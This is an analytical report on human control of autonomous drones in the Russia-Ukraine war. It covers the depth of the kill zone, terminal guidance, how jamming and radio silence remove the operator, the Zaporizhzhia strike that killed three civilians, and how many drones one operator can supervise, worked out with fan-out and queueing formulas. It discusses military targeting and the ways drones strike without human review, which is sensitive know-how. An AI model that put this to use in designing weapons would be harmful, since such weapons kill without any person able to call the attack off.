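# Human control of autonomous weapons in contactless warfare: operator ratios and no-go zones

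## What contactless warfare is, and the five decisions in an attack

Contactless warfare is fighting in which soldiers of the two sides seldom meet and remotely operated or autonomous machines do most of the killing. The main example is the war between Russia and Ukraine, where the front runs for some 1,200 km, from the Russian border in Sumy region to the Black Sea. Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022 with long columns of armoured vehicles, but in late 2026 drones watch the ground on both sides of the line so closely that a soldier who puts his head out of a foxhole may be killed. Soldiers and analysts call this area the kill zone. Armed forces fighting there want machines to do more of the work, including making some of the choices about whom and what to attack.

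### The kill zone

In a May 2026 interview, Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces (its separate military branch for drones), said the kill zone was at least 25 km deep on each side of the front (Levytska, 2026, *Kill zone on both sides of front line reaches 25 km*). According to LB.ua's (2026) account of the same interview, he counted only the depth at which drones do damage regularly enough to make repeated movement dangerous even for soldiers on combat missions, not the distance a drone can fly. Michael Carey's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Lieber Institute, 2026) cites that figure alongside other assessments of 15 to 20 km. Brigadier General Yevhen Lasiichuk, whose corps fights near Pokrovsk, gave a depth of 20 to 25 km and expected it to reach 30 km by the end of the year (Euromaidan Press, 2026, *Ukraine's eastern kill zone is 25 km deep*).

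Estimates of the zone's width differ partly because it has widened over time. In Euromaidan Press' *Storm a treeline?*, a Ukrainian drone officer recalled a zone of 3 to 5 km in 2023–24. Kizilov's *"Kill zone" on Ukrainian front line now 10 km wide* (2025) reports that Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, gave a figure of 10 km in October 2025. Some of the growth is deliberate. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) describes how Ukraine set up special "Drone Line" units to push the zone from 10 to 15 km beyond the foremost Russian troops.

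The zone also has no single edge. The Bulgarian article *Задава се нов рекорд* (2026) summarises the work of the French analyst Clément Molin, who divides the Russian side into three belts. Within 5 km of the front, Ukrainian drones spot any movement and strike at once, and most Russian deaths occur there. Between 5 and 30 km, the drones mainly attack columns and groups of soldiers, though in a few sectors they also hunt single infantrymen at that distance. Beyond 30 km, fixed-wing drones attack trucks, trains and depots. Depths of 5 km and 30 km can therefore both be right, depending on whether they refer to a man on foot or a convoy.

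Estimates of how much of the killing drones do are harder to reconcile, because the people who give them are counting different things. Rob Lee, a former US Marine who follows the war from Ukraine, and other analysts attribute 80 percent of all casualties to drones in NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026). Shekhovtsov's *Russia’s War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing* puts the share at 70 to 80 percent for both sides together. Lasiichuk gives the same range for "damage" in his own sector. Brovdi's figure in LB.ua's *Мадяр* (2026) is 85 percent of targets hit. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, gave the highest figure, telling the New York Times that Ukrainian drones inflict about 95 percent of Russian casualties along the front (Kramer, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot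 Program, Ousted Minister Says*, 2026). Two months later, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) gave Fedorov's 95 percent as a share of strikes.

Some of the gap probably arises because the estimates count different sides' losses. Russia drops bombs of up to three tonnes from aircraft onto Ukrainian positions, so drones may well cause a smaller share of Ukrainian casualties than of Russian ones. But the 95 percent figure also comes from the man who built the drone programme, and none of these accounts includes the count behind its figure. The range of 70 to 80 percent is safer to use, and it is high enough to support the rest of this report.

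### How contactless it really is

In many places Ukraine keeps fewer than ten soldiers on a mile of front, by Lee's estimate. They sit underground in groups of two to four, hundreds of yards apart, and work mostly as spotters, reporting Russian movement to drone operators further back who carry out the attacks. A spokesman for Ukraine's 59th Brigade told NPR that one group needed four hours to walk a kilometre because the men had to hide each time they heard a drone. Darkness doesn't hide them, since the drones carry thermal cameras. Russian commanders have mostly stopped sending infantry forward in vehicles and instead send groups of two or three on foot. An analysis by Euromaidan Press found that 60 to 70 percent of these men die before they reach Ukrainian lines.

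"Contactless" is still an exaggeration if taken literally, because the small groups do get through. In August 2026 Meduza's *Russia and Ukraine are sending assault groups deep behind enemy lines* (2026) described raids more than 10 km deep and sectors where the two armies' positions had become intermixed, with villages changing hands several times a week. Such raids also endanger drone crews. The Irish Times' *‘Whatever Trump and Putin agree, we’ll fight the invaders’* (2026) reports from the dugout of a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Seal, who works 7 to 8 km from the Russian positions. Infiltrators sometimes come within 4 or 5 km, and he keeps an automatic rifle a few steps from his screens.

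### Why people want machines in there

Soldiers now die doing any job in the open, including routine ones. Ground robots therefore bring food, medicine and ammunition to the front and carry wounded soldiers back, and some are armed with machine guns. In UNN's *Due to drones, the "kill zone" at the front is increasing*, Syrskyi linked the robots to the depth of the zone, because evacuation gets harder as the zone deepens.

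Ukraine also lacks infantry. A Ukrainian officer near the town of Dobropillia says Russian troops there outnumber Ukrainians about six to one. *Russia's Army Bleeds Faster Than Ever and Still Walks Backwards* (Boserup, 2026) puts the number of Ukrainian soldiers absent without leave at 200,000. Russia has more men but is losing them faster. President Zelensky claimed that 54,000 Russians were killed or severely wounded in October 2026, but no independent source has verified the figure. Boserup adds that Russian recruitment is falling and that Moscow has just appointed a general to copy Ukraine's ground robots.

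Taking infantry out of the zone still leaves a need for pilots, who are also scarce. Seal and his partner fly throughout daylight, and in summer they slept three or four hours a night. Zelensky says Ukraine will build 10 million drones in 2026, and Russia expects to make more than 7 million. Nobody can train pilots at that rate, which is one reason commanders want one person to look after many drones. The other is jamming, which cuts the radio link between pilot and drone.

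Fedorov describes three stages that follow from these pressures. First, robots and remotely piloted drones take over the front line. Next, autonomous systems attack targets. Finally, he told Kramer, there will be "autonomous drones fighting autonomous drones". In an earlier interview with Kramer, in *Enter the killer robots*, he went further and said that no people would remain in the kill zone.

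The first stage has begun. For the second, Fedorov says Ukraine has used strikes on occupied Crimea to test a drone that chooses its own targets with no radio connection to a pilot, but has not mass-produced it. No outside source has confirmed that test, and in the spring Kramer found that AI in Ukrainian weapons was at an early stage and mostly useful for helping pilots spot camouflaged tanks. As for the third, drones already fight other drones every day, but people control them. Seal's job, for example, is to fly a small drone alongside a larger Russian one and blow both up.

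Fedorov's sequence is better read as a plan than as a forecast, because he has a stake in it. In September 2026 he launched an "Army of Robots", which is to take a Russian position without infantry within a year, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026). Some Ukrainian commanders think he is out of touch with the trenches, and the autumn's fighting gives their view some support. In September Ukrainian infantry and armour attacked near Lyman, and by mid-October they had retaken 107 square miles (about 280 square km), according to their commander. Hindustan Times' *Ten Months of War to Gain 46 Square Miles* (2026) quotes George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, who concludes that heavy vehicles can still move despite the many drones overhead. They could do so only after drones had wrecked Russian supply lines and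 Ukrainian forces had hit the Russian drone pilots, and the attack was made by one of Ukraine's best corps, with ample resources. This is evidence against an empty battlefield any time soon, but not evidence that armies will want fewer machines.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has the most widely quoted definition of an autonomous weapon. As Outlook India (2026) reports it, such a weapon, once activated, can "select and apply force to targets without further human intervention". Its sensors detect heat, shape, movement or speed, and its software compares the readings with a target profile, which is a preset sensor pattern such as the outline of a tank. If the two match, the weapon attacks. The person who activated it may not know which object it will hit or when.

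Two other kinds of system are often called autonomous but are not autonomous in the ICRC's sense. A person carries out the attack with a remotely piloted drone, even if software holds the course or draws boxes around vehicles on the screen. In a system that recommends targets, software sifts images, tracks objects and proposes what to hit, but a person decides whether to fire.

Resistance to jamming does not make a weapon autonomous either. A drone that navigates by comparing its camera view with a stored map can keep flying without a satellite signal and still wait for a person to approve the target. A weapon can also pick its own target with quite crude sensors and no sophisticated AI on board. Ukraine's defence ministry describes new interceptor drones that do most of the chase themselves, but only after an operator has picked the incoming drone and ordered the attack. If that description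 is correct, they count as piloted under the ICRC's wording.

### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and officials more often describe human control in terms of a loop. A human is in the loop if they approve each attack, on the loop if the weapon attacks by itself but they can stop it, and out of the loop if they neither approve attacks nor can stop them. Outlook India notes that these are not agreed legal categories. They also group together arrangements that have very little in common.

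"In the loop" is the vaguest of these terms because it covers very different kinds of control. It applies to Seal, who watches the video from his own drone, and ideally an intercepted feed from the Russian one as well, and presses the button when the two are side by side. It also applies to a pilot who marks a vehicle on the screen and then loses the picture while software steers the drone through its last few hundred metres (terminal guidance), and to an officer who gets a list of targets from a computer and approves each in a few seconds. Carey's essay for the Lieber Institute calls that last arrangement "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". He considers the requirement that a human approve every attack "effectively dead", since it assumes a working link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare. This overstates the situation at the front in 2026,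 where pilots like Seal still press the button, and Carey acknowledges that drones on fibre-optic cable keep a link that nobody can jam. Still, his three assumptions are a good list of what can go wrong.

The other labels are also imprecise. On warships with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, the captain chooses beforehand among sets of rules for different threats, and the system fires within those rules without the captain approving each interception. This can be called "on the loop" because the crew can step in, but the label leaves out the choice of rules, which involved most of the human judgement. A British armed forces minister argued both that there "must be a human in the loop" and that it must be possible to take the human out "when required".

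### The five decisions

Splitting an attack into its decisions makes it easier to see who controls what. Suppose a Ukrainian unit wants to stop Russian supply trucks on a road 12 km behind the front.

1. Where and when to attack. The commander picks a stretch of the road and the two hours after dawn.
2. What kind of target. The commander limits the attack to military trucks, which leaves out cars and ambulances.
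3. Which target. Three trucks come down the road, and someone or something settles on the second.
4. Whether to strike. The truck is in reach. Is it really military, who is standing next to it, and is it worth hitting now?
5. Whether to call it off. With the drone seconds from impact, a civilian car pulls up beside the truck, and there is still time to steer into a field.

The same truck can burn at the end of all five with very different people, or nobody, behind the later ones.

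| Decision | Pilot flies the drone to impact | Terminal guidance, link lost after the pilot marks the truck | Autonomous weapon, human can stop it | Autonomous weapon, no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where and when | Commander | Commander | Commander | Commander |
| What kind of target | Commander | Commander | Commander, through the target profile | Commander, through the target profile |
| Which target | Pilot | Pilot | Software | Software |
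| Whether to strike | Pilot | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Whether to call it off | Pilot | Nobody | Supervisor, if quick enough | Nobody |

The loop labels cover only the last two decisions in the table. "In the loop" refers to the fourth and "on the loop" to the fifth. The pilot in the second column counts as in the loop yet cannot save the people in the civilian car, while the supervisor in the third column, who is only on the loop, perhaps can. Even when a weapon is out of the loop, a commander has chosen where to send it and what kind of target it should seek.

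The decisions in a real attack are not always easy to separate. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone struck a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Outlook India, human operators directed the drone to the station, and software on board then appears to have picked out the exact object to hit, probably the propane tanks. This account rests on wreckage and the judgement of Ukrainian officers and specialists, and Russia has not confirmed it. If it is right, whether a human chose the target depends on whether the target was the station or the tanks. How much a human chose also depends on how narrowly the first decision was drawn, since a drone sent to one building has far less to choose from than one sent to 30 km of road.

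A commander can also program part of that first decision into the drone as a no-go zone. From here on, "no-go zone" means an area, loaded into a weapon before launch, that the weapon may not enter or where it may not attack on its own. A village beside the supply road would be one. People also use the phrase, and similar ones such as "exclusion zone", for the kill zone, the ground too dangerous for human beings. LB.ua called Brovdi's 25 km belt a "no-fly zone", though drones fly there all day.

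## How jamming and radio silence remove the operator from an attack

### One attack with a working link

In the earlier example, a Ukrainian commander has ordered an attack on military trucks on a Russian supply road 12 km behind the front in the two hours after dawn. The pilot who carries out the order sits in a dugout behind his own line and watches the view from the drone's nose on a screen or in goggles. Soldiers call this type a first-person-view (FPV) drone. For the first few minutes he sees fields and tree lines, and decides only which route to take and whether to turn back.

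When the drone reaches the road, the operator starts to search. Three vehicles appear as small shapes in a shaking picture. He takes them for trucks and picks the middle one. As the drone descends, the truck fills more of the screen, and he can make out details he couldn't see from a kilometre away, such as a red cross on the side or a man standing by the door. He uses this better picture to decide whether to strike, and he can change his mind until impact. If a civilian car pulls up, he steers the drone into the field.

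So the pilot has the best information in the last few seconds, when he is also most likely to lose the picture. His radio link needs a clear line to the drone, and a drone diving at a truck drops behind trees and folds in the ground. TWZ's *Drone Warfare's Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* lists this loss of contact near the ground, which happens even without jamming, among the weaknesses of piloted drones. Another is the limited range of line-of-sight control, which TWZ puts at a dozen miles or so (about 19 km), and usually far less. A pilot 7 km from the Russian positions, like Seal, would be 19 km from this road, so his unit would probably need a second drone in the air to relay the signal.

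### When the link goes

If the link fails on the way to the target, the drone does not attack. It may circle until contact returns or fly back to a point its crew set in advance. If the link fails during the dive, nobody is steering a plain FPV drone, and it will hit its target only by luck. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that the two armies jam the front so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets. Jamming on its own therefore stops attacks, and an attack goes ahead without its operator only if an army has loaded software that can start or finish it.

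Attackers also do without a link because a drone that transmits reveals its presence, and the enemy can trace the signals to the pilot and attack him. Radio silence removes both dangers, but it also deprives the people below of a warning. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence minister, wrote in early July 2026 that a drone detector "no longer saves you", after Russian drones without antennas appeared over the city of Zaporizhzhia. Levytska (2026) reported his warning in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, three days before the strike that killed three people in the city.

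If the link is lost, the commander's two decisions out of the five still stand, but nobody can call the attack off. The pilot's choice of a particular truck stands only if he had already marked it. His decision to strike stands in a weaker form, because he approved what he could see at that moment and nobody sees the sharper picture that comes later.

### Four ways to run the attack

Four arrangements are in use or being tested in Ukraine. They differ in what can break the operator's link to the weapon and in how much a person can still see at the critical moment.

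| | Live radio link | Fibre-optic cable | Terminal guidance | Launch towards an area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can cut the link | Jamming, terrain, distance | A broken cable | Jamming, terrain, distance, but the attack continues | There is no link |
| Radio signals the enemy can detect | Yes | No | Yes, while the link lasts | No |
| Last view a person has of the target | Until just before impact | Until impact | When the pilot marks it, or later if the link holds | None |
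| Last decision a person can make | Calling it off | Calling it off | Whether to strike; calling it off only if the link holds | Where, when and what kind of target |

A fibre-optic drone unspools a thin cable behind it as it flies. The cable carries video and commands, so jammers cannot block them. Russia was the first to use such drones on a large scale, according to Hindustan Times. The cable can break and its length limits the drone's range, but while it is intact, the pilot makes every decision up to the explosion. This makes it the best of the four arrangements for human control.

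The pilot may not use that control to spare anyone. Gwara Media's *Russian fiber-optic FPV drone hits gas station in Kharkiv, injures woman* (2026) reports that a Russian fibre-optic drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv on 7 July 2026 and injured a 53-year-old woman. Russian forces had first attacked Kharkiv with such a drone in February, and from July they did so more often, against petrol stations and other civilian infrastructure.

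Armies also try to maintain the radio link. Since 2025 Russia has used mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals, and it relied on them more after SpaceX blocked Russian troops' unauthorised Starlink satellite terminals in February 2026. These networks help against jamming but don't allow radio silence, because some drones must still transmit.

### Terminal guidance

Both armies routinely use terminal guidance, in which software finishes an attack on a target the pilot has marked. Soldiers also call it last-mile autonomy. Amy McAuliffe, who studies weapons technology at the University of Notre Dame, describes an example from November 2025 in Salon. A Ukrainian FPV drone lost contact with its operator after the operator had selected what was probably a Russian tank, and software guided the drone through the final stages of the attack.

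That drone was not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, because a person had chosen the tank. US policy makes the same distinction, according to *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

The farther a drone is from its target when the pilot hands control to it, the more control he gives up over the attack. A drone flying at 100 km/h needs 18 seconds to cover 500 m. In that time a truck doing 40 km/h travels 200 m, which may take it from an open road into a village. The pilot can keep watching and break off the attack if the link holds, but if it fails at that point, his approval is based on what he saw 18 seconds before the drone explodes.

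In September 2026, according to Hindustan Times, Ukraine's defence ministry said that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. It also reported tests that month in which each drone had to detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle, lock on to it from at least 500 m away and hit it while the pilot kept his hands off the controls. Both claims are the ministry's own, and it is promoting the technology. The tenfold figure is hard to interpret without the starting number, and it leaves out the misses. McAuliffe writes that no reliable estimate of the number of these drones exists and that they seem to make up a small share of the millions both sides have sent out. A tenfold rise from a low base would fit with that.

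The ministry added that a human decides whether to use the technology. This is a weaker assurance than it sounds, because a commander who launches a weapon that picks its own targets has also decided to use the technology. Human control in those tests depends on whether the pilot marked the vehicle or the software found it and the pilot merely let it go ahead, and "detect and lock on" could describe either.

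Commanders still have good reason to want terminal guidance. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm, sells a module that adds it to other makers' drones. The firm says the module starts at $150, adds 10 to 20 percent to the price of a drone, and raises hit rates two to five times. These figures come from the seller, but even a doubling of the hit rate would be well worth the added price.

People can easily mistake this for something more advanced, partly because Ukrainians use the word "autonomous" loosely. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukraine had no formal definition of the word and that its military used "autonomous systems" interchangeably with "unmanned systems". Predictions have also been premature. Brovdi said in September 2024 that Ukraine's drones would need no human pilots within six to eight months, according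 to TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*. Nine months later, in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Stepanenko (2025) agreed that such software could get drones past jamming and reduce the need for operators, but concluded that the revolution had not yet arrived.

### Launching towards an area

Weapons that fly without a link to an operator are not new. American Tomahawk cruise missiles have for decades found their way by comparing the ground below them with stored images, and Russia's long-range Shahed drones fly to fixed coordinates with nobody steering. In both cases a person picks the target before launch, so the lack of a link removes only the chance to call the attack off.

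The new step is to let the drone's software choose the particular target. A crew loads a target profile and sends the drone to a stretch of road or part of a town, where the software attacks whatever matches closely enough. A setting determines how close the match must be. TWZ points out that an army fighting for survival might accept a poor match to get more attacks, while one under pressure to protect civilians might demand near certainty. Whoever chooses the setting decides in advance how often the weapon will be wrong, without seeing what it will hit.

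Public evidence for this arrangement in combat comes mainly from three cases, and it is uneven.

### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist published a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian games entrepreneur who now makes drones, that ten quadcopters went to the front in 2024 in what he called "Terminator mode". He made the claim at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test around the middle of that year near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut that both armies were fighting over.

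According to Smith in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, the drones flew towards the battlefield and then switched to a mode in which their software searched a defined area and attacked what it found. From that moment there was no connection and no video, Kokhanovskyy says in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. At least two soldiers died, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. Kokhanovskyy said of the method, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." His company has not repeated the trial.

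If he is right, people chose the area and the time and very little else, hardly even a kind of target. A weapon set to kill everything in the area does not distinguish between a rifleman, a medic and a resident who stayed behind.

The only source for the claim is a man who sells drones. Kyiv has not confirmed it, and Gerald Mako, writing in Small Wars Journal, thinks it probably won't, because Ukraine officially fields no weapons of this kind. The drones sent nothing back, so the number of dead must come from another observer, perhaps a reconnaissance drone or soldiers who saw the field later. Mako also writes that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, which can't be literally true if the ministry tests terminal guidance in public. McAuliffe's version, in which a human must verify the target at that stage, fits better.

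McAuliffe also questions in Salon whether the drones selected their targets independently, because some reports describe them as preprogrammed. If the crew entered fixed points on the map, the test resembled a small Shahed raid, but if they entered an area and let the software search it, the drones were autonomous weapons. Kokhanovskyy's reference to everything found "in this particular area" suggests a search. His account is plausible and would not have been technically surprising in 2024, but it comes from the maker and falls well short of proof.

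### Russia's V2U

The evidence for the V2U, a Russian attack drone, comes from wreckage. Ukrainian intelligence described the drone in June 2025, when Russian forces were using it in the north-eastern Sumy region. OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025), a machine-written summary of press reports, says that it searched for and selected targets by computer vision, running on a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells to students and robot builders, among others. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, the V2U also navigated by camera, which Ukrainian intelligence interpreted as a way to rely less on satellite navigation because Ukraine jams it.

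Early V2Us may have had a link to an operator, since Ukrainian intelligence listed an Intel wireless adapter among the parts. The variants Ukraine recovered in late 2025 apparently had no such link, since McAuliffe writes that they no longer contained the external communications equipment that would suggest an operator's control. She ranks the V2U at the advanced end of what either side has used.

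Wreckage of this kind shows what a drone was able to do, but not how it was used. A V2U without an antenna may have been searching for its own target when it came down, or flying to a building that somebody had picked the day before. More direct evidence of what V2Us have attacked is scarce. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) reports that they have hit groups of people, including at markets, but it is another machine-written summary of press coverage, which is weak evidence for such a serious claim.

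Beskrestnov regards the V2U as a trial for something much bigger. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), he says the Russians spent several years training its software before succeeding, and have now put a similar system into the Molniya, a small fixed-wing drone with a range of 50 to 60 km. He says Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month. Most Molniyas presumably still have pilots, but the number gives an idea of how quickly Russia could spread the software if it works. He gave the interview on 7 July, the day after one such drone killed three people.

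### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. On 6 July about six Molniyas flew into the city towards a petrol station 14 km from the front. One missed the station. The Insider reports that it failed to get round a nearby building. It exploded against a wall close to people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, died.

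Most public information about the drone comes from the New York Times investigation published on 24 August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the Ukrainian specialists' evidence point by point, and the table separates that evidence from the conclusions people have drawn from it.

| What Ukrainians found or observed | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras but no control antennas on the drones | Nobody steered them in flight | Whether they flew a preset route to a fixed point |
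| No radio signals from the group of about six | Nobody steered them in flight | Whether they flew a preset route to a fixed point |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside | The drones could analyse images on board | What software ran on 6 July |
| Terrain images on an unencrypted computer | The drone could navigate by camera | How it chose its target |
| Code listing kinds of object to recognise and attack | The software could pick out a target | How wide an area it would search, and whether it did so on 6 July |

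Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* also says that the absence of antennas would not by itself prove that the drone chose its target. The code is much stronger evidence. According to the Polish newspaper, Ukrainian experts concluded from it that the system had learned to recognise and attack propane tanks, among other objects.

The link between this evidence and the drone that killed three people is uncertain, because that drone exploded. The Times reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from a photograph that the device was its product. Rzeczpospolita says those two drones came from earlier attacks. Meduza reports that Ukrainian officials attributed the unencrypted computer to the drone that struck the city, but notes that this drone's wreckage does not appear in the Times article. Outsiders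 have therefore seen similar hardware, but they rely on Ukrainian specialists' account of what the code contains.

The drone very likely flew without a pilot, since its group was radio-silent and its sister aircraft had no antennas. Its target is less certain. Investigators think it was aiming for the station's propane tanks because its software could recognise them, but it hit a wall, so the point of impact can't confirm this.

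### Was it fully autonomous?

Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at CSIS, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Her claim is narrower than most of the headlines because it covers only documented cases of Russian drones killing civilians. In Rzeczpospolita's version, she also said it would be the first only if the findings hold up. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, said that machines "are making decisions to strike".

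McAuliffe, in Salon, calls the strike a "less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting" because people selected the petrol station as the target area and software picked only the final aim point. TechRadar goes further, claiming that the drone merely locked on after a human operator had picked the target, which would make it ordinary terminal guidance. But the article gives no evidence for this claim and also reports that the drone chose its own final target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz takes a position in between, saying that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

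These writers agree on nearly all the facts but differ over how much freedom the software had once it arrived. The evidence fits two different missions. In the first, the crew picked this station and its tanks from a photograph, and the software only had to find them again, which is close to what a Tomahawk does. The person who planned the flight therefore chose the target. In the second, the crew sent the drone to the neighbourhood of a station, set to hit anything that looked like a propane tank. A tank in the next yard would have done as well, so the software made the choice. Knowing how far from the station the drone would have searched, and what it would have done if it had found no tank, would settle the question. Hindustan Times favours the second mission, writing that operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target.

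On that reading the drone was an autonomous weapon, though a tightly constrained one. The crew knew the place to within a city block or so and the time to within minutes, and left only the choice of object to the drone. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, it had far less freedom than the drones near Bakhmut.

Under either mission, nobody looked at the scene before the drone struck, and nobody could call it off. Colonel Markus Reisner of the Austrian army says in 24ur's *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* that a pilot may hesitate or change his mind at the last moment, while an algorithm reacts to the pattern it has learned regardless of who is nearby. A pilot might also have flown round the building, but might have seen the people and attacked anyway, as the strike on the Kharkiv petrol station a day later suggests. The oil company Ukrnafta (2026) says Russian attacks destroyed more than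 30 of its stations in the first seven months of the year. Whoever ordered that campaign had already made the most important choice, to treat petrol stations as targets.

In future, outsiders will find it hard to tell a drone with terminal guidance from one that picks its own target, because the two can have the same airframe, camera and computer and differ only in their software and in what a person did before launch. A drone without a link also leaves no operator's log or video. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could examine the software only because the Russians had not encrypted it.

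## How many drones one operator can supervise

A drone with a working radio link can still go unsupervised if its operator is watching another drone. Seal, the Ukrainian pilot, flies one drone at a time and gives it his full attention. Armed forces would like pilots like him to supervise five drones, or a hundred. The operator ratio is the number of drones per supervisor, written 1:5 for one person and five drones.

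The number of drones one operator can supervise depends on what the operator still has to do. Nobody can steer five drones at once, but sending five drones to five stretches of road takes only a few clicks. Judging whether a truck is military is between the two in difficulty, and the operator has limited time to do it because the drone and the truck are both moving.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers have a simple formula for the largest number of robots one person can handle, which they call fan-out (FO):

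FO = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to restore its performance. If a drone can search a road alone for 240 seconds and then needs 60 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to four other drones for 60 seconds each before the first one needs attention again. So FO = NT/IT + 1 = 240/60 + 1 = 5.

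The idea dates from the early 2000s. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, credit it to the computer scientists Olsen and Goodrich, while Bush (2015), in *Shared UAV enterprise operator pooling framework (SUAVE)*, credits Olsen and Wood. The formula gives an ideal upper limit that holds only if the drones are alike, do separate jobs and never need help at the same moment.

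Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, pointed out that it also leaves out the time a drone spends waiting for its operator. They added that waiting time (WT) to the time the drone needs:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 60 seconds before the operator gets to it, the number of drones one operator can supervise falls from five to 240/120 + 1 = 3.

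Drones wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that they need attention. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of delay in a simulation. Twelve people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Each did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with 13. Three people used each of the four versions of the software. The simplest version was a table of times and targets. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, which put him on the loop.

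Unnoticed problems caused 63 percent of the waiting in the quieter session and 72 percent in the busier one. Operators left drones circling because they had forgotten to fire, or let them fly into areas covered by enemy air defences. Even in the version that fired by itself, waiting cut the predicted number of drones per person by 36 percent. The cut was largest, at 67 percent, in the version that warned operators of upcoming busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Operators got so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

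Each version had only three participants, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising. Their correction is also rough. It adds the time a drone waits in a queue to that drone's needs, but the operator is working on another drone during that time, so some of the operator's time is counted twice. This has a limited effect because most of the waiting came from operators not noticing that a drone needed attention. Boeing's Phantom Works paid for part of the research, but a manufacturer of military drones had little reason to want a lower number.

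### A queue of strike approvals

Fan-out works like a timetable, and trucks don't keep to one. A second example, with illustrative numbers, shows what that does to strike decisions.

Suppose ten drones watch Russian supply roads, and the software on each flags a possible target 12 times an hour. The operator looks at every one and decides whether to strike, which takes him 20 seconds on average. That makes 120 reviews an hour, or 2,400 seconds of work in every 3,600, so he is busy 67 percent of the time. With 15 drones he would be busy all the time. The fan-out formula gives the same limit. Each drone flags a target every 300 seconds and the review takes 20, which leaves 280 seconds when the drone doesn't need him, and 280/20 + 1 = 15.

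Long before that limit, requests start to pile up. If they arrive at random, and the length of a review varies at random too (exponentially, in the standard model), queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator looks:

wait = review time × busy share / (1 − busy share)

At ten drones that is 20 × 0.667/0.333, or 40 seconds.

| Drones | Operator busy | Average wait before he looks | Average time to a decision |
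|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 5 s | 25 s |
| 5 | 33% | 10 s | 30 s |
| 8 | 53% | 23 s | 43 s |
| 10 | 67% | 40 s | 60 s |
| 12 | 80% | 80 s | 100 s |
| 14 | 93% | 280 s | 300 s |
| 15 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 500 m in 25 seconds. If it spots a truck from 500 m and keeps flying toward it, and its operator is supervising ten drones, it reaches the truck before the operator has opened the average request. At that ratio, about 44 percent of requests wait longer than 25 seconds. The average decision, including review, comes in time only if the operator supervises no more than three drones, and even with three, more than a third of decisions come too late.

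A drone waiting for its operator's decision can keep circling, but that uses up battery and gives people below time to shoot at it. A truck moving at 40 km/h also travels about 670 m in the 60 seconds an average decision takes. The drone can instead look for another target, which wastes the flight, or strike without an answer, which makes it an autonomous weapon.

The example's results depend on its assumptions. If every review took exactly 20 seconds, the average wait at ten drones would halve to 20 seconds. If trucks came in convoys, requests would bunch together and the waits would be longer. If a careful review took 40 seconds instead of 20, seven or eight drones would take up all of the operator's time. In each case, delays still become serious well before the operator runs out of time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people's performance dropped markedly once they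 were busy more than 70 percent of the time, which in the original example means supervising more than ten drones.

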